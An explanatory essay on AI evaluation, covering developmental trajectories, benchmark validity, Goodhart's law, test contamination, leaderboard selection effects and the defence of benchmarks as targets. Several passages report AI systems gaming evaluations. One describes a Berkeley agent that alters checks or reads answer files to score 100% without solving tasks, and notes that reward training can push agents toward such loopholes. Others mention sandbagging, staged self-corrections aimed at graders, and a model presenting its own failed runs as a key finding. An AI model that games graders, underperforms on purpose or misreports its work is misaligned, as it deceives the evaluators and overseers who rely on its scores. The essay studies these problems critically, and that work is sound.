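# Evaluating Learning Systems by How Their Abilities Develop

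## What does it mean to judge a learner by its trajectory instead of its score?

A learning system is anything whose performance changes with experience, such as a child, a rat in a maze or a computer program that adjusts itself to examples. People usually judge such systems by a score. They give the learner a fixed set of tasks, count the successes and compare the total with another learner's. Developmental psychologists, who study how abilities appear and change as children grow, often ask instead when an ability appeared, what came before it, which mistakes the child made on the way and whether it slipped back for a while. These questions are about a developmental trajectory, which is the course one or more abilities take, including their order, speed, errors and reversals.

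The computational linguist David Schlangen suggested carrying this habit over to machines. *Targeting the Benchmark* (Schlangen, 2020), a critique of testing in language technology, ends by imagining a future in which "the real benchmark might be the developmental trajectory" and the tasks would be "only measures, not targets". Schlangen had noticed that human language grows from simple exchanges to complex ones, while the models of the time started from scratch on every task. He makes two proposals, and a researcher can accept either without the other. The first is to look at the whole course of learning instead of its end point, and the second is to stop treating the test tasks as goals.

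### How developers train and test a model

Most current AI systems are neural networks, which are layers of simple processing units joined by connections whose strengths are numbers called weights. In training, the network produces an answer (for a language model, usually a guess at the next word of a text), and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the error a little smaller. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* divides this process into stages. Pre-training runs for weeks or months on billions or trillions of examples and produces a general "base model". Post-training then refines the base model with narrower data or with rewards for good outputs. Developers typically alternate between post-training and testing until they are satisfied with the results, before building the model into a product.

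During training, developers save copies of a model's weights, called checkpoints. Anyone who has a checkpoint can run the model exactly as it was at that moment. Child psychology has no equivalent, since nobody can go back and test a child as she was a year ago. Some developers publish their checkpoints for research. Pythia, a family of 16 language models, comes with 154 checkpoints per model, according to *LensLapse* (2026). The Allen Institute for AI published 267 for a single model that *Semantic Alignment of AI Models* (2026) examines. Researchers rarely need them all. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) used about 20 per model to work out the order in which skills emerge.

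A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2026) lists four parts of a classic benchmark: a problem to solve, a dataset split for training and evaluation, a metric, and a public leaderboard. Its example is MNIST, where the problem is to recognise a handwritten digit from a small grey image and the metric is the share of correct answers. The best methods now reach about 99.87%, so MNIST scores no longer show which of two good methods is better.

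The score itself is an average. For a model f and n evaluation items, each with an input x and a correct answer y, the measured error is

R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ),

where ℓ is the error on one item. What people want to know is the error to expect on new items. Freiesleben and Zezulka give three conditions that together make R̂ a fair estimate of it. The evaluation items must have had no influence on the model, they must be independent draws from the same source as the new items, and there must be enough of them.

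Even a fair estimate covers only items of that sort, and people usually want to talk about something broader, the construct. The *Assessment Glossary* from the National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME), a professional body for people who build and study tests, defines a construct as the "concept or characteristic the test is designed to measure." In the benchmark GSM8K, the construct is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the tasks are grade-school word problems, and the scoring rule is an exact match with the right answer.

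Construct validity is the degree to which a score reflects what it is meant to measure. A model may reason correctly but lose the point because it wrote its answer in the wrong format. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 expert reviewers examine 445 benchmarks for language models, and found that 78.2% defined what they were meant to measure. Only 53.4% offered any evidence of construct validity, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

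If each of a learner's scores reflects skill at formatting, following the learner over time does not fix the problem. The curve consists of those same scores, so it shows how skill at formatting changed.

### Two learners with nearly the same score

A learning curve plots performance on one task against training or experience. Hermann Ebbinghaus is usually credited with the first, in an 1885 book on how many repetitions he needed to memorise strings of meaningless syllables. *The Shape of Learning Curves* (Viering and Loog, 2021) uses the term only for a plot of expected error on unseen data against the number of training examples, and calls the plot of a single training run a "training curve". Many machine-learning researchers now use "learning curve" for both, which causes little confusion if the writer names the horizontal axis.

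A developmental trajectory can draw on many such curves. *DevBench* (2024) describes two examples. One study estimated when a language model acquires each word from changes in the probability the model assigns to that word during training. The other looked for the point at which a model starts to assign higher probability to grammatical sentences than to ungrammatical ones, for a range of sentence structures.

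Take an invented case. Two models sit the same 100-question test at four evenly spaced checkpoints.

| | Checkpoint 1 | Checkpoint 2 | Checkpoint 3 | Checkpoint 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learner A | 20 | 70 | 72 | 72 |
| Learner B | 10 | 30 | 55 | 71 |

A's final score is one point higher than B's, but that gap is too small to show which is better. On a 100-question test, a score near 72 has a standard error of about 4.5 points just from the choice of questions. Their histories differ much more. A gained 50 points, then 2, then none, while B gained 20, then 25, then 16, so someone with money to train one of them further would probably pick B.

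Averaging each row gives A 58.5 and B 41.5, which misses the difference and reverses the investor's choice. Viering and Loog object that a similar summary, the area under the learning curve, treats every amount of training as equally likely to matter. It also cannot distinguish a learner that is better with little data from one that is better with a lot. If B goes on to overtake A, their curves will cross, and which learner is better will depend on how much training they have had.

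Choosing B is still risky, because its gains have begun to shrink and it may stall at 73. A's flat stretch is also harder to interpret than it looks. When William Bryan and Noble Harter measured telegraph operators in the 1890s, they found plateaus during which scores stayed flat while the skill was reorganising, from single letters to words and then to phrases. The control theorist Dmitry Novikov retells this case in *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026), a survey of a century of such curves, and adds that a plateau can also be an artefact of averaging, when one score pools several skills that improve at different times.

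A plateau also doesn't have to mark the limit of what the learner can do. In a standard model of training with noisy updates, the error settles at a floor proportional to the step size, the amount by which the algorithm moves the weights each time, so halving the step size halves the floor. If A's score stalled at 72 for this reason, its developers could get it improving again by lowering the step size. A score could also level off because the step size is approaching zero. *Semantic Alignment of AI Models* reports that a model's internal representation of meaning stopped shifting as its developers lowered the step size to zero.

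Novikov's main argument is that the shape of a learning curve depends chiefly on the material and only secondarily on the learner. Suppose a learner masters any situation the first time it meets it and never forgets. If 100 situations turn up equally often, the share it cannot yet handle after t encounters is about e^(−t/100), which halves about every 69 encounters. If the same learner instead meets a few common situations and many rare ones, with the k-th most common turning up in proportion to 1/k², the unmastered share falls roughly as one over the square root of experience, so each halving takes four times the total experience. Novikov admits that his model leaves out transfer from one skill to another, which is a large omission for anyone interested in language models. But the model is enough to show that we can't infer a learner's inner workings from the shape of its curve. He also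 shows that differences among learners, among situations, or within the mathematics of the training procedure can all produce the same shape, and he considers these causes practically impossible to distinguish using data.

The form of the test also matters. *Behaviour Is an Incomplete Measure of Reasoning Development* (2026) reports an experiment with one network design and one family of reasoning problems, posed either in words or in symbols. Learning to chain three relations took 13,055 epochs (rounds of training) in words and 70 in symbols. A psychologist who saw only the two learning curves might well have concluded that they came from different kinds of learner.

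The histories of A and B are a reason to expect different things of them and a good reason to run another test, but they do not establish that B has more potential or that A has none left.

### Two kinds of time

The checkpoints of A and B come from training, when the weights change. A finished model can also change while it works. A coding agent, which is a model that acts through software tools, may try a fix, read the error message and try something better. It can do this without any change to its weights, because it can use the record of its earlier attempts and the feedback on them.

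Measurement theorists write θ (theta) for an ability. *A Measurement Science Roadmap* (Truong, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) uses θᵢ for learner i's ability when it is fixed and θᵢ(t) when it varies with time. Nobody observes θ directly. Learner A's final 72 is evidence about θ at one moment, and its four scores are rough readings of θ(t). The unit of t might be words of training text on the first axis, and attempts or hours of work on the second.

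Freezing the weights therefore does not guarantee a fixed θ. Two models could leave training with equal ability and then improve at very different rates on an unfamiliar task. Most tests of agents would not measure this difference. *EdgeBench* (2026) surveys existing benchmarks and finds that even those with long, realistic tasks mainly record whether the final result was good enough, not how much the agent learned from feedback during the run. *Bootstrapping Developmental AIs* (2023) raises the related worry that conventional testing is designed for systems that do not change after testing, while some systems keep learning in use.

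### Measures and targets

Schlangen also proposes distinguishing measures from targets by how people use a task. The same forty questions can serve as either. They are a measure when someone uses them to find out about an ability and nothing has been optimised for success on them. If developers try to raise the score, or a training process optimises for it, the score is a target.

In *Measuring Up*, the education researcher Daniel Koretz (2008) imagines an employer comparing the vocabularies of young applicants by testing each of them on 40 words. A typical high school student knows about 11,000 root words (Education Week, 2008), so the test covers only a tiny fraction of an applicant's vocabulary, but it still works if the 40 words are a fair sample.

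Then somebody gets hold of the list and teaches it to every applicant. Suppose one applicant knew half of a stock of 11,000 words, so she would have known about 20 of the 40 on the list. After the lesson she gets all 40 right. She has learned only 20 words, but her score now suggests she knows twice as many words as she does. Koretz says the 40 words were a good choice, and that the preparation made the conclusion about her vocabulary wrong. The same thing happens when a teacher drills a class on the list for a coming vocabulary test.

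Real teaching programmes show a milder version of this. Rogde, Hagen and colleagues (2021) pooled studies of programmes meant to improve children's spoken language. The programmes had large effects on the words they taught but limited effects on standardised vocabulary tests, and there was no clear relation between the two. Children's gains on the taught words were therefore a poor guide to their vocabulary in general.

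Aiming at a list is sometimes reasonable. Koretz mentions a teacher who wants to know whether her class has learned this week's words. She is happy if nearly everyone gets nearly everything right, and she draws no conclusion about the children's wider vocabulary. Aiming at a list becomes a problem when the list is a sample of something larger and people work on the sample. Economists and test designers call a general form of this problem Goodhart's law, the observation that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control.

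Machine learning was vulnerable to teaching to the test from the start. Schlangen pointed out that language benchmarks were used for both training and testing, and compared this to a school that prepares its pupils specifically for its tests. The test items were normally kept out of the training data, as Freiesleben and Zezulka's first condition requires, but the models had practised on thousands of other items from the same collection.

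A single score can still be informative. If an applicant takes Koretz's test once, without having seen the words beforehand, the score means roughly what the employer thinks it means. A trajectory can also be gamed, just as a score can. *Interactive Evaluation Requires a Design Science* (2026) warns that agents may learn to produce showy plans and staged self-corrections when tests grade the steps they take through a single task. Those steps are also called a "trajectory", although they need not involve any development.

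Scores for improvement over training would have their own weaknesses. B beats A on total gain, by 61 points to 52, but A's developers could reverse that result without changing the model by measuring from an earlier checkpoint where it scored 5.

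## Why does a test measure less well once people aim at it?

Goodhart's law comes from a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, in which the economist Charles Goodhart wrote that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once somebody puts pressure on it to control something (quoted in Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018, *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*). For example, a central bank might notice that the money supply and spending have moved together, and restrain the money supply in order to restrain spending. Banks and borrowers then find other ways to lend and borrow, so the link weakens even if nobody cheats.

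The psychologist Donald Campbell made a related claim in the same decade about social statistics, such as crime figures and school test scores. He thought that the more people rely on a number for social decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and that the number will then tend to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". Goodhart's sentence doesn't mention this harm to the processes themselves. A school that drills its pupils for a reading test may end up with misleading scores, which would bother Goodhart, and worse reading lessons, which was Campbell's additional worry.

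The version most people know comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, in a 1997 article about the auditing of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Escaping AI’s Measurement Trap*, by Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco, applies this wording to AI benchmarks and, like many writers, credits the idea to Goodhart. Strathern's sentence is easier to remember than Goodhart's but makes a stronger claim. Taken literally, it means that a benchmark becomes useless as soon as a developer tries to do well on it. Goodhart wrote only that regularities tend to collapse, so if he was right, we have to find out how much of the relationship between score and ability survives a given amount of pressure.

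### Four ways for score and ability to come apart

Manheim and Garrabrant imagine someone who cannot observe their goal directly and so acts on a metric instead. In AI testing, the goal might be a model that reasons well, and the metric might be its benchmark score. They use "Goodhart effect" for any case where optimisation causes the statistical relationship between the goal and the metric to collapse, and they describe four mechanisms, which often occur together.

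The simplest mechanism is regressional, and it needs no bad behaviour and no change to any model. Suppose a score S is the sum of a system's ability A and an error E:

S = A + E

Set the average ability to zero. Errors also average zero, they are independent of ability, and the two have equal variance, so luck contributes as much to the differences between scores as ability does. Someone now tests many systems and picks one that scored 2. The best guess is that half of the 2 is ability and half is luck, so its expected ability is 1. When both quantities follow a normal distribution, the general formula for a system that scored s is

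expected ability = s × Var(A) / (Var(A) + Var(E)).

With a more accurate test, where the error variance is one third of the ability variance, the fraction is 1 / (1 + 1/3), or three quarters, so the system that scored 2 has an expected ability of 1.5. If the buyer retests it with fresh questions, she should expect a score of about 1.5 and may wrongly conclude that the system has got worse.

The gap between score and ability widens as people select from more systems. With equal variances of 1, as before, the top scorer among 10 systems will score about 2.2 on average and have an ability of about 1.1. The top scorer among 100 will score about 3.5 and have an ability of about 1.8. Selecting from the larger group finds a better system, but the overstatement also grows, from 1.1 to 1.8. The top scorer is still the best bet as long as the errors are of similar size for every system.

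Some of this error is easy to reduce. Using 10,000 questions instead of 100 would cut the standard error of a score near 72 from about 4.5 points to about 0.45. But adding questions doesn't reduce errors that affect every question in the same way, such as those that occur when a model consistently outputs answers in a format the scoring rule doesn't accept. Manheim and Garrabrant consider the regressional effect unavoidable because no metric is exact.

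Extremal effects appear when selection pushes scores into a range where the usual relationship between the score and what it measures no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was built for. Something similar can happen near the top of an AI benchmark whose answer key contains mistakes. If the key is wrong on 20 of 1,000 questions, a perfect reasoner scores 980. A model that scores 990 must have matched at least 10 of the wrong answers, perhaps because it has seen the key. A higher score is therefore a sign of better reasoning only up to 980.

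The relationship between a test score and an ability can also fail outside the range where people learned it. Examiners have long experience of what a good mark in a law exam implies about a human candidate, who has a human memory and has studied for a few years. That experience is a much weaker guide to a model that has read most of the published law.

Both of these mechanisms involve only choosing among existing systems, whereas causal effects arise when somebody intervenes. A model's reasoning ability normally affects its answers, and its answers determine its score. If developers train the model on the answers to the test, they set its answers directly, and the score stops depending on reasoning. If somebody edited the recorded score, it would no longer depend on the answers either.

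A test can also measure less well after people improve a common cause of test scores and real performance. Suppose models that follow instructions well tend to do better both on a benchmark and in real work, so developers train every model to follow instructions almost perfectly. The models may all be better, but the remaining differences in their benchmark scores now come from other things, so the benchmark is less useful for predicting which model will do the best work. Manheim and Garrabrant give the same analysis of a teacher who trains general test-taking skill. Her pupils' results on two different tests become less closely related, although nobody is worse off.

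Adversarial effects require a second party with its own aims. The standard example, which may not be historical, is a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India that led people to breed cobras. A leaderboard's operator wants to know which model is best, while a developer wants the customers and investors that a high rank attracts. Manheim and Garrabrant think Campbell's law is closest to this mechanism. Gasser and colleagues compare it to the Volkswagen scandal of 2015, in which engineers wrote software that recognised an emissions test and changed how the car ran during the test.

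A developer may also want a model to score low, for example to get it past a test for dangerous abilities. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, by Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, mentions research on "sandbagging", in which a developer programs a model to underperform.

Eriksson and colleagues reviewed about 110 publications criticising benchmarks, more than half of them from 2023 or later, and sorted the complaints into nine groups. They collected works mainly about the shortcomings of benchmarks and did not by default include articles that proposed or used them. The review is therefore a good catalogue of what can go wrong but a poor guide to how often it does. We need studies that measure a particular distortion to estimate how common it is.

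### Test items in the training data

Developers train language models on enormous amounts of text from the internet, which can include published benchmarks. Researchers call this contamination, and it is often accidental. According to Gasser and colleagues, OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 disclosed that parts of several standard benchmarks had got into the training data by mistake, and Meta's report on Llama 2 identified similar problems.

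We cannot tell from contamination alone how much a score is inflated, because a model may have seen a question and learned nothing from it. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) measured the inflation on GSM8K, the collection of grade-school word problems, by having people write about 1,200 new problems of the same kind without help from language models. They matched the new set, GSM1k, to the old one on features such as the number of steps in a solution and the share of problems that people could solve. None of the models could have seen the new problems, so a model that did much better on GSM8K had probably overfitted to that collection.

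Accuracy fell by up to 8% on the new problems, and several families of models did worse at almost every size. Models that could more readily generate the original GSM8K problems tended to have larger drops (Spearman's r² = 0.36), as one would expect if memorisation explained only part of the inflation. However, many of the strongest models showed hardly any drop, and every model could solve a good number of the new problems. Most of a model's GSM8K score still reflected an ability to do arithmetic problems, even though the benchmark had been public for more than two years and developers cared a great deal about it.

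Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI, describe a more recent check of the same kind, using a benchmark in which models play the strategy game Slay the Spire. The game is nearly ten years old and models have learned a lot about it, so Epoch's researchers also tested models on its sequel, which came out in 2026. At the hardest setting, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra won 17% of its runs in the original and 35% in the sequel.

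The model's results on the original are therefore unlikely to have come only from memory. This doesn't rule out some contribution from memory, because the sequel's hardest setting is easier. The best human players win an estimated 85% of runs in the original and about 95% in the sequel. Zhang and colleagues could measure the inflation because they had matched the difficulty of their two tests.

### Training on the test's format

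A developer who keeps every test question out of the training data can still add thousands of similar ones, such as other multiple-choice exam questions. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) call this "training on the test task". They are concerned that developers do it to different degrees, which makes their models hard to compare, but they do not regard it as malpractice.

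Researchers compared more than 50 openly available models, some trained before November 2023 and some after, on GSM8K and on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. Among models pre-trained with the same amount of computing power, the newer ones scored roughly 7 percentage points higher on MMLU and 17 higher on GSM8K. The researchers then trained all the models on the same large set of practice questions for each benchmark and tested them again. The newer models' advantage, which had looked like the result of two years of better engineering, largely disappeared.

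The most natural explanation is that the newer models had already had this sort of practice, and a further experiment supports it. On two other benchmarks, the newer models had no clear lead when the researchers scored the models by the probability they assigned to each written-out answer. When the researchers put the same questions into MMLU's format, with lettered options, the newer models moved ahead. The models' knowledge was the same in both versions, so part of the lead must have come from the format.

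Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt recommend giving every model the same practice before comparing them. In terms of Koretz's vocabulary test, this is like coaching all the applicants equally instead of trying to find out who has been coached. The method requires training each model further, which outsiders often can't do with the leading commercial systems. It also measures how good a model is after practice, and a customer who plans to use the model as it comes may care more about how good it is now.

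Format can matter even for the strongest current models. An EconoTimes article of October 2026 gives the ARC Prize Foundation's two results for GPT-6 Astra on the foundation's ARC-AGI-3 benchmark. The model scored 62.7% with the standard harness, the software that passes tasks to a model and carries out its actions, and 99.9% with an adapter for the provider's own system. OpenAI's announcement highlighted the higher figure. The 62.7% may be too low because the standard harness hinders the model for reasons unrelated to the puzzles, or the 99.9% may be too high because the adapter does some of the solving.

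### Submitting many models and publishing one

A developer who enters several versions of a model in a competition and publishes only the best result will look better than one who enters a single version. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) studied this on Chatbot Arena, a website where users put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the answer they prefer. The site uses these votes to rate each model. The study analysed about two million of these contests, involving 243 models from 42 providers.

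Researchers found that a few large companies could privately test many versions of a model before a release without having to publish the results. Meta tested 27 before releasing Llama 4. To see how much luck affected the ratings, the researchers submitted two identical copies of one model under different names, which received 1,052 and 1,069.

The regressional mechanism explains why this helps. Suppose 27 versions are equally good and their ratings vary by chance with a standard deviation of 10 points. The best of the 27 will then be rated about 20 points above its true level, on average. If the versions really differ, testing them is also useful to the developer, because the highest-rated one is probably among those that users like most. The arena's operators defended private testing on these grounds and said that it was open to every provider. The inflation from luck would also disappear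 if the published rating depended only on votes cast after release.

Singh and colleagues identified a second advantage that fresh votes would not remove. Companies whose models appear in more contests see more of the questions that users ask, which gives them more material than their competitors for training on the test task. The researchers estimated that OpenAI and Google had each received about a fifth of the arena's data, while 83 models with openly available weights had together received about 30%. In an experiment, adding arena data to a model's training more than doubled its win rate on a test built from arena questions.

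Companies also select which results to advertise. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in a review of OpenAI's latest model that the benchmark graphs in the company's announcement are "as always somewhat selected" to make the model look good (Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*). The incentive to score well is strong enough that companies spend heavily on individual scores. Eriksson and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing power to get a high score on an earlier ARC-AGI benchmark.

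### Exploiting the grader

Agents can also get full marks without completing the task. A coding benchmark typically runs automatic checks on the program the agent has written. If the checks run on a machine the agent can alter, it may be able to change them so that they always pass. It may instead find the correct answers in a file it can access.

A team at the University of California, Berkeley, built an agent in 2026 to look for such weaknesses. *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) reports that the agent scored 100% on six well-known agent benchmarks, about 98% on GAIA and 73% on OSWorld without solving a single task. GAIA tests general assistants on questions that require several steps, and OSWorld tests whether an agent can operate an ordinary computer.

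The Berkeley researchers designed their agent to cheat, so these figures measure how weak the graders were. They don't measure how many of the models on the public leaderboards exploited those weaknesses. But a high score on one of those eight benchmarks did not by itself prove that an agent had done the work, so someone had to read the records of what it did. Training that rewards an agent for passing the checks encourages it to find the same loopholes, because the reward is the same whether or not it does the task.

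Unlike contamination, this kind of distortion is usually something the operator can fix. The operator can run the checks on a separate machine, keep the answers elsewhere and test the grader with an agent that does nothing. Less deliberate flaws are probably more common. According to Mantell and Stewart, Epoch AI reviewed a batch of benchmarks in October 2026 and judged one sound and three flawed, but lacked the information to judge four others.

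### Two models that tie on an index

These studies each examine a particular benchmark. Another approach compares benchmark scores with how well models do in actual jobs. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 were roughly tied at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into a single number. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave these two and four other models tasks from Epoch's own work and graded the results by hand against the standard Epoch expects of its employees. No model met the standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2.

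The percentages are shares of a list of requirements. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) describe a similar exercise from a month earlier in *We tried to automate Epoch*. They explain that 100% would mean Epoch could safely hand the task over, and that 65% is still a failure. They also give an example of the kind of mistake that lowers the score. GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, ran a small experiment on other models and allowed them too little text for their answers, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities.

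Hong and colleagues give three reasons why benchmark results exceed practical usefulness. Benchmark designers often set the difficulty by what earlier models could do instead of by what people can do, and they prefer tasks that are easy to grade. Developers also sometimes train for the benchmark, like a student being coached for a college entrance exam. Only this third reason is an effect of aiming at a test, since the first two would exist even if developers never looked at benchmarks.

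The 17-point gap may not measure how much OpenAI had trained for benchmarks, because several other things could have produced it. Mowshowitz's impression of GPT-6.2 Astra is consistent with training for benchmarks. He finds it very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly and poor at working out what the user wanted, and a model like that would do better on automatically graded benchmarks than with Epoch's staff. But he is summing up his own experience and other users' reactions.

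Chance is one possible explanation for the 17-point gap. Mantell and Stewart describe the October exercise as 11 tasks, with one attempt per model at each. With so few tasks, one or two bad attempts make a large difference. Suppose the gap between two models varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 30 points. The average gap over 11 tasks then has a standard error of about 9 points, and a gap of 17 would fall a little short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Hand grading adds some variation too, since two people can reasonably disagree about whether a chart is clear.

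The two models may also be good at different things. An index gives equal scores to a model that is excellent at mathematics and ordinary at programming and to one with the reverse profile. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, found a difference of this kind between the previous versions:

| Epoch index | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| All benchmarks | 166 | 164 |
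| Software engineering | 164 | 167 |

GPT-6 Astra also set a record of 170 on the mathematics version of the index. Epoch's October tests covered graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centres and the design of experiments, none of which is mainly mathematics. So a model whose strength is mathematics could score high on the index through real ability and still do worse than expected on Epoch's tasks.

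If that is right, other kinds of work should favour the other model, and at least one set of tasks does. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) tested recent models on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, biology, law and finance. GPT-6.2 Astra came first, although they considered it bad at software engineering. Rankings also depend on settings. Mowshowitz notes that on an index from Artificial Analysis, another testing company, Fable 5.2 leads at its highest level of effort and ties with its rivals one level down.

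The history of the Epoch exercise doesn't settle the matter either. In October, the two previous versions tied at 65%. Fable's successor then did much better, but GPT-6 Astra's did not. This may be because OpenAI concentrated on benchmarks or because Anthropic improved its model at office work.

A version of Zhang and colleagues' method could separate these explanations by giving both models new questions written to match those in the benchmarks behind the index. If GPT-6.2 Astra's scores fell much further than Fable's, preparation for the old questions would explain part of its place on the index. If neither model's scores fell, it would be more likely that the index and Epoch's tasks measure different abilities. Until someone runs this test, the gap is good evidence that models tied on the index can perform differently at a particular job, but weak evidence about the cause.

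### Is the decay inevitable?

Gasser and colleagues argue that what they call the measurement trap is worse for AI than for schools or companies, because no human has to study the test and work out how to beat it. Benchmarks feed directly into the reward that a model learns to maximise, they write, and the model adapts while the evaluation is going on.

This is true of some systems but not of AI testing in general. A model with frozen weights does not learn from taking a benchmark, except for what an agent picks up during a single run. For the score to affect the next version, developers usually have to see it and change the training data or the rewards. Gasser and colleagues' description fits best where training uses an automatic grader similar to the benchmark's, because a loophole in the grader can then shape the model before anyone notices.

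Evidence on how far benchmarks decay is mixed. The Berkeley agent got perfect scores with none of the ability being tested, whereas years of exposure inflated GSM8K scores by at most 8%, and by almost nothing for many of the best models. How quickly a benchmark decays seems to depend on how easily someone can raise the score without the ability. A large model can memorise a thousand arithmetic problems, but this is not much easier than learning to do arithmetic, whereas altering a file is far easier than repairing a program. If a benchmark has no easy shortcuts, a developer who aims at it may have to build the ability after all, and the defence of benchmarks as targets starts from this possibility.

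Gasser and colleagues' practical advice applies even if decay is not certain. They want the bodies that oversee AI to check regularly whether a score still correlates with the ability or risk it is supposed to track, and to let every benchmark expire unless someone has revalidated it. They list warning signs, such as a sudden jump to near-perfect scores, or benchmark gains with no matching improvement in real use. They would also replace single overall scores with several measures that constrain one another, because a model can get better in one respect and worse in another while its total stays the same.

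They also suggest that evaluators should treat a benchmark's decline as data instead of just replacing the benchmark with a harder one. In a small example of this, GSM1k, Zhang and colleagues gave models both the old problems and new ones. They learned which families of models had been fitted to the old test and by how much, which no GSM8K leaderboard could have shown.

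## What is the case for using benchmarks as targets?

Many of the methods behind today's AI systems came out of contests where everyone openly tried to raise a score. People who defend benchmarks as targets mostly accept that competing this way inflates scores. They argue that the competition has also produced real abilities, and that the inflation has rarely been large enough to change which methods look best.

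### The common task method

Early AI researchers often promised far more than they delivered. In 1966, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert gave a group of students one summer to build a significant part of a visual system. Freiesleben and Zezulka describe how years of such disappointments left DARPA, the US defence agency that funded much of the work, unsure whether anyone was making progress. In the late 1980s it adopted what became known as the common task framework. DARPA gave research groups the same narrow problem and training data, then tested their systems on data they had not seen.

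The statistician David Donoho thinks that using benchmarks as targets, more than any particular invention, explains why machine learning has moved so fast. In *Data Science at the Singularity*, Donoho (2023) describes how this works when the data, the code and the leaderboard are all public. After one group publishes a method, another can download the data and code, reproduce the score instead of taking it on trust, change something and see whether the score improves. If it does, everybody else can start from the improved version.

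The best-known example of a benchmark used as a target is ImageNet, a contest in sorting photographs into 1,000 categories. The lowest reported error rate fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.57% in 2015. In 2012, a neural network called AlexNet beat its rivals by about 11 percentage points, which persuaded much of the field to switch to neural networks. CASP, a contest in predicting the shapes of proteins, has run since 1994, and two of the people behind its most successful entry shared a Nobel Prize in 2024.

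A target also directs effort. Nguyen (2026) suggests in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* that AI systems may still be bad at learning continually over long periods partly because nobody has a strong benchmark for it.

A critic can reply that money and hardware produced the progress credited to benchmarks. Donoho estimates that the world's computing capacity has grown perhaps 10,000-fold since the smartphone era began, and no similar field has been given the same resources without leaderboards. He answers that contests had already raised face, fingerprint and voice recognition from poor to human-level performance, using various methods that preceded deep learning. This is better evidence than ImageNet alone, although it is one experienced observer's account and not a controlled comparison.

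Donoho also thinks contests are not enough by themselves. If competitors keep their code private, as they could in the Netflix Prize, others can't build on the winning entry or find out whether it won through lucky tweaks. The companies with the strongest AI models now keep most of their code and training data private, so his argument supports their use of benchmarks less strongly.

### How much harm does reusing a test do?

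Statistical theory gives a good reason to worry about leaderboards. Suppose 1,000 teams each build a model without any information about a test of 10,000 items. With 95% confidence, every team's score will be within

√(ln(2 × 1,000 / 0.05) / (2 × 10,000)) ≈ 0.023,

or 2.3 percentage points, of its model's true accuracy. The number of teams appears only inside a logarithm, so many teams can safely share one test.

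The guarantee fails once people use their scores to decide what to try next. Even if they learn only whether each attempt beat the record, 1,000 rounds of yes-or-no feedback can lead to about 2¹⁰⁰⁰ different models. A guarantee that covers all of them allows an error of about 19 points. *The ladder mechanism for ML competitions* describes one remedy: commit in advance to a rule for how the leaderboard responds to new entries, such as reporting a new score only when an entry beats the previous best by a set margin.

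A competitor could exploit a leaderboard without looking at the data. If she submits 1,000 sets of random answers to 10,000 yes-or-no questions, reverses every set that scores below half, and takes the majority answer to each question, her combined entry will score about 60% on the leaderboard and 50% on new questions. Google Research's *The reusable holdout* (2015) described unreliable leaderboards as a widely observed problem in machine-learning competitions.

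In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for ImageNet and for CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny images in ten categories, to find out how much damage a decade of reusing the original test sets had done. They drew images from the original sources and repeated the original selection process as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet, but the models' ranking hardly changed.

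| Test | Model | Old accuracy | New accuracy | Old rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PyramidNet | 98.4% | 95.5% | 1 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet | 95.9% | 89.7% | 16 | 14 |
| CIFAR-10 | cuda-convnet | 88.5% | 77.5% | 30 | 30 |
| ImageNet | PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |

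Later models tended to lose the least accuracy on the new test images. If researchers had been fitting their models to the old images, these models should have lost the most, because they followed more rounds of tuning. Each point gained on the old test corresponded to about 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 test and 1.1 on the new ImageNet test. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder, and they could reproduce the old ImageNet accuracies almost exactly by choosing only the easiest candidate images.

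This argument rules out overfitting as the main cause, but a little overfitting is still possible. A harder test tends to spread out the scores of models that are bunched near the top of an easier one, which could hide a small loss from overfitting.

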